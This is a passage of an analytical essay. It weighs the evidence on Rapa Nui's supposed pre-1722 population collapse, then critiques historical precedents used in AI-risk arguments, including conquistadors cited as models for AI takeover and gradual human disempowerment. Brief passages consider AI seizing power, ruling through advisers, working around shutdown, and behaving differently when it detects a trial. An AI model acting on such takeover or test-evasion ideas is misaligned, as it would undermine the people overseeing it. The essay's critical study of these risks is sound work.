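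*Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024) mapped the stone-covered fields and found that earlier work had greatly overstated their area, which weakens population estimates of 17,000 or more. The islanders also had other food, so the population size cannot be determined from the fields alone.

### Two readings of the radiocarbon dates

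Lima and colleagues made the best statistical case for a decline before 1722. They added up 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 archaeological sites to make an index of population, the method that Riris and colleagues used for their 16 regions. The index fell between 1430 and 1550 and again between 1640 and 1700. They then tried to explain its movements with a standard equation for growth in a limited space:

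population at the next step = population now × e^(*r* × (1 − population now / *K*))

Here *r* is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and *K* is the number of people the island can support. The population grows while it is below *K* and shrinks if *K* drops below it. With a fixed *K*, the equation accounted for 61% of the variation in the index. Letting *K* change with palm pollen or with an index of Pacific climate raised this to 90%.

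Lima's team concluded that demographic collapses had occurred, driven mainly by a drying climate. They described deforestation as a result of the demand for farmland and "not a cause in itself of population collapse". Even if they are right about the declines, a writer can't accurately cite their paper in support of Diamond's mechanism, because they rejected it.

Their climate evidence is less direct than readers might infer from the 90% figure. The palms declined and the climate index rose over the same centuries, so either can fit the population index without having caused the change in population. In modern records, the climate index accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the island's yearly rainfall. The leaf-wax record is more direct, but it shows a drought starting in about 1550, just as the first of the two population declines ends. The drought could help explain the second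 decline.

DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, argued that the first decline never happened. Laboratories use a curve to convert radiocarbon ages into calendar years, because the amount of radiocarbon in the air has varied. The Southern Hemisphere curve is steep between about 1375 and 1500, so each date from that period falls within a short span of years. A common way of adding up the dates turns this into a tall spike, and the drop after it looks like a falling population. DiNapoli's team also found that Lima's team had counted the settlement at Anakena as about 15 sites and had included about 70 dates from ceremonial platforms, which may reflect religion more than population.

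For their own analysis, DiNapoli and colleagues used 201 radiocarbon dates from 47 locations, all linked to houses or food production. They made four versions of the same growth equation, with *K* either fixed or varying with palms, climate, or both. For each version, they drew 250,000 combinations of settings, simulated the radiocarbon dates each would produce, and kept the 1,000 combinations whose simulated dates best matched the real ones. In all four versions, the population grew fairly steadily until Europeans came. The estimated effects of palms and climate were close to zero.

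The team treated the dates more carefully, but they claimed too much when they wrote that their results "falsify claims of a population decline". They admit the sample was too small to tell the four versions apart. The effects of palms and climate could have been positive or negative, and a small sample can hide a moderate decline as well as create a false one.

The equation also limits what the test could find. If 3,000 people lived on the island, *K* suddenly halved to 1,500, and *r* was 0.8% a year (about what the team estimated), the population would fall by only about 24 people in the first year and would still be above 1,900 after a century. A model like this can show a decline over several generations, but not a war or famine that killed half the islanders in ten years.

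### Fifteen genomes

Ancient DNA is better suited to detecting a sudden crash. If a population shrinks to a few parents, their descendants inherit many of the same stretches of DNA, and this pattern fades at a predictable rate over generations. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues looked for it in the remains of 15 islanders in a Paris museum. These islanders were born after the supposed crash of the 1600s and probably before the slave raids of the 1860s. The sample is small, but each person in it had many ancestors alive in 1600.

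The team estimated the "effective" population size, a measure of genetic diversity that is usually well below the number of people alive. It was lowest about 28 generations before these islanders were born, at roughly the time of settlement, and then rose steadily. To check that the method would have detected a crash, the team simulated crashes of varying date and severity and compared the simulated genomes with the real ones. A second test used the total length of DNA that each person had inherited in matching copies from both parents.

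| Share of the population lost in the crash | Main test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 50% | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Less than 50% | Not separated from no loss | Not ruled out |

Diamond's estimate of a 90% population loss fails both tests. These results are the strongest evidence against his version, and they do not depend on radiocarbon curves or guesses about the soil. But they would be compatible with a loss of a third. On an island of 3,000 people, that means 1,000 deaths, which survivors would have called a catastrophe.

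The results also depend on the simplifying assumption that the population grew at a constant rate after settlement. The simulations matched the real genomes only if growth was below 0.3% a year. At that rate, 3,000 people in 1722 would imply more than 700 in 1250, a large number to have arrived by canoe. Real growth was presumably faster at first and slower later. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues warn against reading their curve as a count of people, and it is safer to treat it as a test for a large crash than as a history of the population.

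### What remains of the case for a collapse

Bahn and Flenley argued for a collapse before Diamond did. Flenley's studies of pollen from the island's lakes had shown that the island once had a palm forest. They also pointed to unfinished statues in the quarry, many obsidian blades that could have been weapons, and the islanders' traditions about war and hunger. The dates and genomes cannot show that the islanders lived in peace, and it would be odd to dismiss what the Rapanui said about their own past.

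The trouble is hard to date. Outsiders wrote down most of these traditions after the 1860s, when few people were left who knew them, so memories of later wars may have been mixed in. Some of the fighting does seem to have come later. According to Marshall, Roggeveen saw people lighting fires in front of the statues and bowing their heads when he landed. A British surgeon who visited in 1868 found many of the statues thrown down. If rival groups toppled the statues in war, they did much of it after Europeans had arrived.

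Valentí Rull, a palaeoecologist who has worked on the island's lake sediments, blames drought. As DiNapoli and colleagues describe his view, dry periods disrupted the society, ended monument building, and drove people from the coast to the crater lake at Rano Kau. DiNapoli's team replies that most of their dates come from coastal settlements and show no such departure, and that people could drink groundwater that seeped out along the shore. The leaf-wax study strengthens Rull's case that the drought was serious. SciTechDaily presents the same study as evidence of adaptation and resilience, but a rainfall record can't show how many people died or whether a chief lost his authority.

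Specialists also disagree about when the islanders stopped building monuments. DiNapoli's team says that work continued after 1722. Lima and colleagues reply that in an earlier study by the same group, the rate of building peaked in about 1450 and slowed from 1550. Both could be right, since a tradition can fade for two centuries before it ends. It therefore remains possible that drought contributed to a loss of political organisation, that there was a local famine, or that the population fell moderately, but a crash that killed most of the islanders before 1722 is very unlikely.

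### The disaster of the 1860s

Rapa Nui's population did crash, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on a model. Roggeveen's men shot 10 to 12 islanders soon after landing, and later ships brought diseases the Rapanui had never been exposed to. Lima and colleagues think there may have been a smaller decline between 1722 and 1774, for unknown reasons. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues write that Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population in the 1860s. A few captives returned after an international outcry. Smallpox followed, and the number of islanders eventually fell to about 110.

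If 3,000 people had lived there before the raids, the loss was 96%, larger than the one in Diamond's lecture. It was also fast and destroyed much of the old political and religious order. By almost any definition, this was a societal collapse. It is a valid precedent for what foreign raiders and new diseases can do to a small, isolated people, but it provides almost no evidence about the dangers of cutting down trees.

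The later disaster probably made the earlier one easier to believe in. Visitors in the late nineteenth century saw a few survivors among enormous fallen statues on a treeless island. Anyone who did not know about the slave ships would naturally have looked for an explanation in the landscape.

### What a person could have noticed

In his 2004 review, Diamond bases his question about the last palm on the premise that the consequences would have been "so obvious" to the people cutting the trees. In the 2003 lecture he said that his students had raised the puzzle and that it "hadn't registered on me", but he had printed almost the same question in 1995.

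Suppose again that the palms disappeared evenly over 500 years. The decline would have been hardest to notice early on, when there was still a large forest to save. A woman who watched the forest from the age of 10 to the age of 50, during the first century, might have seen it shrink from 90% of its original size to 82%. She could easily have missed the change, or welcomed the new gardens. Near the end, a woman watching between the same ages would have seen it shrink from 12% to 4%, a loss of two-thirds of the palms she had known as a child. She would have noticed, but by then her family had been living off gardens and the sea for generations.

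Diamond recognizes this in *Collapse*, where he uses the term "landscape amnesia" for people forgetting how different their surroundings looked fifty years before. He suggests that nobody would have paid much attention when the last small palm fell. This is a good answer to his own question, and writers who quote the question should include it.

If rats were eating nearly all the nuts, a sharp observer could have noticed an earlier sign in the gnawed shells and the scarcity of young palms while the old trees were still standing. But it is unclear what the islanders could have done about the rats. The Tikopians could get rid of their pigs because pigs are large and have owners, whereas nobody on Rapa Nui could have hunted down millions of rats.

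The islanders would also have needed a reason to think that losing the palms would be disastrous. Polynesians normally cleared forest after settling an island, and the islanders' ancestors had done so elsewhere and gone on living there. An informed islander in 1400 could reasonably have expected more cleared land to feed more people. She might have worried about firewood or thin soil, but she could not have known that a long drought would begin in 150 years, or that slave ships would come three centuries after that.

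The last-tree question rests on two unproven assumptions. The first is that a person cut down the last palm, but the tree may have died of old age and left no seedlings because rats had eaten its nuts. The second, more important assumption is that ruin followed. Cutting down a tree to plant sweet potatoes seems irrational only to someone who already believes that the planters starved.

The evidence supports the claim that people and the rats they brought with them destroyed nearly all of Rapa Nui's palms, and that the islanders were still farming there when Europeans arrived. It does not support the claim that the islanders cut down all their trees and that most of the islanders died as a result before any European arrived.

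## Citing a collapse in an argument about AI risk

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, so people who want to predict the result of building one often look for something similar in the past. Optimists do this as much as pessimists. Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution* describes commentators "either entranced or alarmed" by AI who have used historical analogies, such as Gutenberg's printing press.

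The warnings mostly concern one of two outcomes. In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems seize power against people's will. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture. Either could happen without a societal collapse. Factories could run at full speed and governments could collect more tax than ever after people had lost control of both. A writer who cites Rome or Rapa Nui is therefore comparing a loss of complexity with a loss of control, and has to explain why the first is evidence about the second.

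### Three conquests

The best-argued precedents for a takeover are conquests. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) describes three. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had defeated the Aztec Empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops, seized ports around the Indian Ocean, through which most of the world's trade then passed.

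Kokotajlo concludes that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer a large region quickly, even if it has few resources, knows little about the place, quarrels internally and is only somewhat better than its enemies in technology and cunning. He infers that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than some people think. His claim is about possibility, and he offers the conquests as counterexamples to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined. The counterexamples are imperfect because none of the three men took over the world, and Cortés and Pizarro gained respect by claiming to represent a powerful king across the sea.

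He also answers the charge of cherry-picking. He admits that history is full of great conquerors, some of whom were probably just talented or lucky, but he thinks three from one small corner of Europe within a few decades are too many for coincidence. He adds that these were not a few successes picked from many failures. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean in which to fail. Finally, he says he had never heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing. He already had the other two cases, predicted that there would be a similar story from the same period, and went looking for it.

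The point about the two empires is the strongest of these, because it uses cases chosen by size rather than outcome. But there are only two cases, and they are not independent, since Kokotajlo himself thinks Pizarro learned from Cortés.

The prediction is weaker evidence than it seems because the person who made it was looking for a success. If 40 expeditions set out in those decades and each had a one-in-ten chance of a spectacular conquest (both numbers are invented), the chance of at least three such conquests would be about 78%. Someone looking for three would probably find them, even though most expeditions failed.

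Many similar expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the Spanish governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led an expedition to Florida. About 300 of his men marched inland in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Ming fleets drove off Portuguese ships near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but in that year Afonso attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it. These failures don't refute the claim that such victories are "occasionally possible", but anyone who wants to use the three stories to estimate how often a small force wins would have to list every expedition that set out, including the less famous ones.

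Readers of the post, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explained most of the Spanish success. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed huge numbers of Indigenous Americans and few Spaniards, and an epidemic had helped to start the Inca civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

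His main reply was that even if disease had killed nine-tenths of an enemy 10,000 times the size of the conquering force, that force still beat an enemy 1,000 times its size. His critics thought that a society which loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because nobody is left to give or carry out orders. He also pointed out, correctly, that Afonso had no help from disease. But Afonso was taking ports, not whole empires, so his success does not show that Cortés and Pizarro could have managed without smallpox.

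Kokotajlo suggested a better way to settle the question, which was to check whether small bands of outsiders took over European kingdoms during the Black Death. He predicted that they mostly had not. This is the right kind of test, because it chooses cases by the pressure they faced rather than by their outcome. But the two pressures differ, because Europe's neighbours caught the plague too, whereas most of the Spaniards in Mexico had some immunity to smallpox.

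The disagreement about disease affects Kokotajlo's proposed mechanism more than his conclusion. He attributes the conquests to better technology combined with diplomatic and strategic cunning, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. His evidence for the cunning is partly a thought experiment. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He calls this a "non-expert guess", and it is hard to check.

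By his own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards were about 1% of their own side, and the two sides may have been equal in size. So a tiny group ended up in charge of a vast alliance, which it later betrayed, more than a tiny army beat a vast one. If anything, that makes the case more relevant to AI. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the first group wins and the advisers end up ruling.

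He has also admitted to a "vague" worry that the conquistadors were all just lucky and that some anthropic selection effect explains their luck. Such an effect arises when the evidence depends on who is around to observe it, as with the historians on the planets that avoided extinction. He didn't spell it out, but the idea might be that people would not be writing about AI today if Europe's conquests had failed, so anyone who does write about it will find lucky conquests in the past. He did not find this plausible. A simpler explanation for why the record looks so lucky is that far more people have heard of Cortés than of Narváez.

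### Thirteen risks and a precedent for each

James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, written with extensive help from AI, describes thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong. It pairs each with precedents "where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm", ranging from colonial empires and mercenary armies to a fungus that takes control of ants. Miller openly states his rule for choosing these precedents, which is to select on the outcome.

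His stated aim is to show that fears about superintelligence have some basis, and the rule is harmless for that purpose. Some of his cases are very good evidence that rewarding a measurement can undermine the thing it was supposed to measure. Chinese buyers used to check the protein in milk powder by measuring nitrogen, so some suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The milk passed the tests, but babies suffered kidney damage and some died. Soviet factories with targets for the total weight of their nails made a few huge, useless ones. These cases have little else in common. Developers also train AI systems to score well on measurements, so AI development shares this step with the historical cases.

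The problem arises when he moves from what can happen to what usually happens. He writes that revolutionary movements "almost always" discover that their most urgent task is to grab as much power as possible, and he lists the Bolsheviks, the Jacobins and the revolutionaries of Cuba, Iran and China. All five took over a country. A movement with no interest in controlling the army and the police would be unlikely to do that, and so unlikely to appear on such a list.

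The section on mercenaries has the same weakness. Miller describes how Rome's Praetorian Guard auctioned off the imperial throne, how Ottoman Janissaries killed sultans who tried to reform them, and how the Wagner Group marched towards Moscow in 2023. To judge how dangerous it is to hire powerful outsiders, a reader would also need to know about cases where the troops stayed loyal. In 1527 most of the pope's Swiss Guards died holding off an invading army while he escaped. Britain has recruited Gurkhas for two centuries, and they have never tried to overthrow its government.

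Another example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In 2012, faulty software lost it $440 million in 45 minutes while engineers tried to work out what to switch off. Miller says this "invalidates the assumption" that human supervisors can reliably intervene in automated processes. The case does show that they can't always intervene, but reliability depends on how often they succeed, and the faults that engineers stopped within seconds did not make the news.

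Miller ends by arguing that past victims, such as the Aztec nobles who let Cortés into their capital, thought they were in control until it was too late. He believes our one advantage over them is that we can see the pattern in advance. But the pattern is clear partly because he has put a hundred disasters side by side. The Aztec emperor had to judge a single arrival, and in his experience most strangers who brought gifts had probably not overthrown anyone.

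### Kemp on AI, and Easter Island in a guide to it

Kemp is more cautious. In the introduction to *Goliath's Curse*, he places AI among the "more hypothetical" threats, after nuclear war and climate change, which researchers have studied more deeply. He mentions a 2023 public statement in which hundreds of AI scientists and other prominent people warned that AI could cause human extinction. He also mentions *R.U.R.*, a 1920s Czech play in which intelligent machines wipe out their makers. He thinks that the fear being old does not mean it was wrong then or is wrong now.

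This part of the book uses history mainly to explain where such dangers come from. Kemp notes that diplomacy in the 1980s cut nuclear stockpiles by about 80%, but that countries have since started new arms races over algorithms and killer drones. He concludes that building controllable AI is useful but short-termist unless people also deal with what drives arms races. This is a claim about a mechanism, so it doesn't depend on how archaeologists interpret Cahokia. Its weakness is that one revived rivalry doesn't show that all rivalries revive. Argentina and Brazil, for example, put their nuclear programmes under joint inspection in 1991 and have not resumed their nuclear rivalry.

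He also suggests that we may already be living through a collapse too slow to notice. Life would seem normal during such a collapse, but it would also seem normal if no collapse were under way, so the appearance of normality does not help us tell which is true.

You On AI's *The Easter Island Collapse* is one of more than 8,500 entries in an online field guide. It opens by stating as fact that Rapa Nui underwent a "catastrophic population collapse". Further down, it says that estimates vary but that the population "appears to have collapsed by seventy to ninety percent" in the century after about 1650. It also reports Hunt and Lipo's view that rats and European contact mattered more than Diamond allowed. A reader who stops after the first paragraph will miss these qualifications. Even the estimate of seventy to ninety percent is hard to reconcile with the ancient genomes.

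Readers of a guide to AI will naturally read the entry as an argument about AI, though it makes none. It draws a lesson about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by taking more, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all held back. People who worry that AI companies are racing each other use the same idea. The dilemma fits Rapa Nui only if the islanders ended up worse off than if they had all spared the trees. They may not have been worse off if clearing the palms made room for crops.

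The entry also calls the threshold "invisible", because nobody could tell when cutting had overtaken regrowth. Better measurements would address that problem. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which people can see where they are heading but need an enforceable agreement to stop. A writer worried about a race between AI companies would do better to cite doping in sport, one of Miller's examples, because athletes and officials generally know the danger and have tried for decades to agree on a way out.

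### An argument that does not depend on past collapses

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the full case for that risk and hardly use past collapses. They start from the observation that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, and they give two reasons for this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

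If AI could do this work better and more cheaply, the need for people to do it would shrink. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose out to one that didn't, and countries would feel the same pressure from their rivals. Losses in one area would then weaken people's position in the others. For example, a company that had grown rich on AI could lobby for looser rules and pay for advertising to make the change popular. All of this could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone.

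The obvious remedies can make things worse. If a government taxed the profits from AI and paid an income to everyone who had lost their job, people would have money again, but they would rely on a state that no longer depended on them.

The paper uses history mostly to support particular steps in its argument. Its main example is the rentier state, which lives on revenue from something like oil and can therefore give its citizens less attention. It argues that South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and that this need helped turn them into democracies. It cites the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes as an example of economic power spreading into politics and culture.

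Kulveit and colleagues treat collapse mainly as a safeguard, whereas Lester Brown and Diamond wrote about it as something to fear. They accept that past societies have done abhorrent things, but argue that those societies still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear along with them. If machines did the work, a state or an ideology could go on harming people without losing anyone it needed, so a terrible system might never collapse.

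So proof that nobody starved on Rapa Nui would not weaken the argument. A critic would have to dispute one of its steps. They could argue that there may always be a lot of valuable work that AI cannot do, or that habit, law or conscience may lead governments to treat citizens decently even when they don't need them. They could also argue that people may notice what is happening and agree on limits in time, which the paper describes as possible but difficult.

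The history that supports those steps needs the same checks as any other precedent. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so a state's dependence on taxpayers may matter more for winning political rights than for keeping them. One country is not enough to settle this, and a fair test would compare politics before and after in every state that gained a large income of this kind.

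The claim that harmful systems eventually collapse is also hard to test without a time limit, because any cruel regime still standing can count as one that has not collapsed yet. If cruel regimes often last for centuries, the old safeguard was weaker than the paper suggests, but that would not make losing it any safer.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a modern economy or state that could run without people. The central step of their argument therefore has no precedent, good or bad. Evidence for or against it will have to come from the present, and they suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

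### Comforting lists

The same test applies when people who think the danger is exaggerated cite prophecies of doom that failed, or technologies that frightened people and turned out well.

A list of failed prophecies includes only warnings that no disaster followed, so it leaves out warnings of a great European war before 1914 and of a pandemic before 2020. Such a list shows that confident people can be wrong about the end of the world. To show that warnings are usually wrong, its compiler would have to collect warnings first and look up the results later. Even that would not be enough for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to compile a list that included a correct prediction.

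Lists of technologies that societies have adapted to usually include the printing press, the power loom and electricity. Whether a technology belongs on the list depends largely on who counts as having adapted. Ocean-going ships could be included, since the world as a whole has got used to them, but the Aztecs of Tenochtitlan encountered them in 1519 and their state was gone within three years. Even where a society benefited from a new machine, the workers it replaced may not have.

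Kulveit and colleagues add that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move on to other work. Someone using a calculator still has to know what to multiply and why. The researchers expect AI to compete with people at nearly everything that involves thinking, which might leave people no other work to move to. If they are right, the societies on the list that fared well faced a different pressure. But this is a prediction, and a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence.

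A simple model in their paper shows another reason for caution. In it, as machines take over more tasks, wages first rise and then collapse before the machines can do everything. People who concluded from a long run of rising wages that automation was good for workers would be right about the past but badly wrong about the next few years. The model shows only that such a collapse could happen, but it means that rising wages are weak evidence against one.

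Anyone arguing for the opposite conclusion can cite the decline of the working horse. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules when tractors and cars began to spread, and only a few million by 1960. The comparison is memorable, but it is selected in the same way, by someone who already knew the outcome. Unlike horses, people can also own shares in the companies developing a technology and vote on whether to allow it.

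*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post on forecasting, says that stories like these are good for conveying a risk but "a bad way to predict the future", because most are too specific to be likely and reduce many interacting causes to a short chain. A better starting point is a set of comparable cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathers reference classes for the risk from AI that surpasses people in general ability, but concedes that such AI is "in a real sense unprecedented".

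The risk of catastrophe looks low if superhuman AI belongs with new technologies, and high if it belongs with meetings between peoples of very unequal power. Neither reference class is obviously the right one, and a writer who picks the one that suits their argument is again selecting on the outcome, this time among sets of cases instead of single cases. It is more honest to give the range of estimates and explain which class seems closer and why.

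### How AI differs from the societies in the precedents

Writers often mention the differences between past societies and AI only when they help their side. Most of them can cut both ways.

| | Why AI could be more dangerous than a precedent suggests | Why it could be less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI systems | Developers may trust a system because they made it | They can test it, change it or switch it off, which the Aztecs could not do to Cortés |
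| Software is easy to copy | One capable system can soon become thousands | Every copy needs chips and electricity, which people still control |
| AI changes quickly | There is less time to respond | People are more likely to notice than if the change took centuries |
| AI spreads worldwide | There may be no unaffected neighbours to help | More people are watching, and they can share what they learn |
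| A system may pursue goals | It might work around attempts to stop it, as a forest cannot | It might have no interest in power, whereas Cortés came to conquer |

A difference between a historical case and AI matters only if it affects the step in the argument that the precedent is supposed to support. Cortés could take risks partly because nobody in Mexico knew what he had done elsewhere. An AI company can run a system through thousands of trials before releasing it, which weakens the comparison a good deal, though less if the system can tell when it is in a trial. For Rapa Nui, the most important difference is probably the speed of change. Islanders might have missed a loss of 8% of the forest over forty years, but it would be hard to miss AI taking over half the jobs in a town in five years. This weakens the claim that nobody would see the danger, but not the claim that competition would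 make people carry on, since people who notice a danger may still be unable to stop it.

### Rewriting a warning

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind that turns up in articles about AI.

> The people of Easter Island cut down their forest one tree at a time, and nine-tenths of them died. They must have seen it coming. Societies that destroy what they depend on always fall, and now we are doing the same thing with AI. Every year we hand over a few more decisions, and one day we will find that we have none left to make.

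It reads well, and nearly every sentence has something wrong with it.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "cut down their forest one tree at a time" | It leaves out the rats, which ate the palm nuts, and a possible drought. |
| "nine-tenths of them died" | The evidence is strongly against a crash that large before 1722. The population did fall by about that much in the nineteenth century, after slave raids and smallpox. |
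| "They must have seen it coming" | This is hindsight. Nothing from the time shows what the islanders expected. |
| "always fall" | One case cannot support a frequency claim. The rule is also close to circular if the writer decides what a society depended on by seeing what it lost before it fell. |
| "doing the same thing with AI" | The writer never explains how handing over decisions is like using up a forest, or why people could not take the decisions back. |

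A version that claims only what the case supports might look like this.

> When Europeans reached Rapa Nui in 1722, nearly all of the palms that had once covered it were gone. People had cleared land, and the rats they brought had eaten the nuts that would have grown into new trees. This may have taken as long as five hundred years, so people would have noticed little change in most decades. There is no good evidence that most of the islanders died as a result, but the forest did not grow back. Small changes can add up to a large one that is very hard to undo. The same could be true of the decisions we hand over to AI, though we can't judge from the island how likely that is.

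This is accurate but much less frightening, and most readers would have accepted the part about AI without hearing about the palms. The example does not even show that people can lose something important by accident, because the islanders may have been glad to exchange the forest for gardens.

The third version has no precedent in it.

> Companies and governments use AI where it is cheaper or better than people. As they need fewer workers, officials and soldiers, those people lose the influence that came from being able to strike, resign or refuse an order. Any company or government that holds back risks losing ground to a rival, so all of them may hand over more to AI than they want to. By the time the loss of influence is obvious, the people who object may have too little power left to reverse it. The argument fails if a lot of important work still needs people, or if governments agree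 early enough on enforceable limits.

The paragraph is duller, but a reader can dispute each sentence with evidence about the present. It is the best choice when the reader has to judge how likely the danger is or decide what to do about it, as in a policy paper. A writer who wants a historical example for one step of the argument could add the rentier states, provided they also mention Norway.

The careful Rapa Nui version suits a talk or general article whose audience struggles to imagine a large change happening without anyone choosing when. It also works as a reply to someone who has just told the popular story, because it keeps the part that is true. The original paragraph is useful only as an exercise. A writer who is unsure which version they need can reread their draft without the precedent. If the argument is just as strong, the precedent was an illustration and can be short. Otherwise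 it was evidence, and the writer needs to find comparable societies that survived and check what specialists say before publishing.
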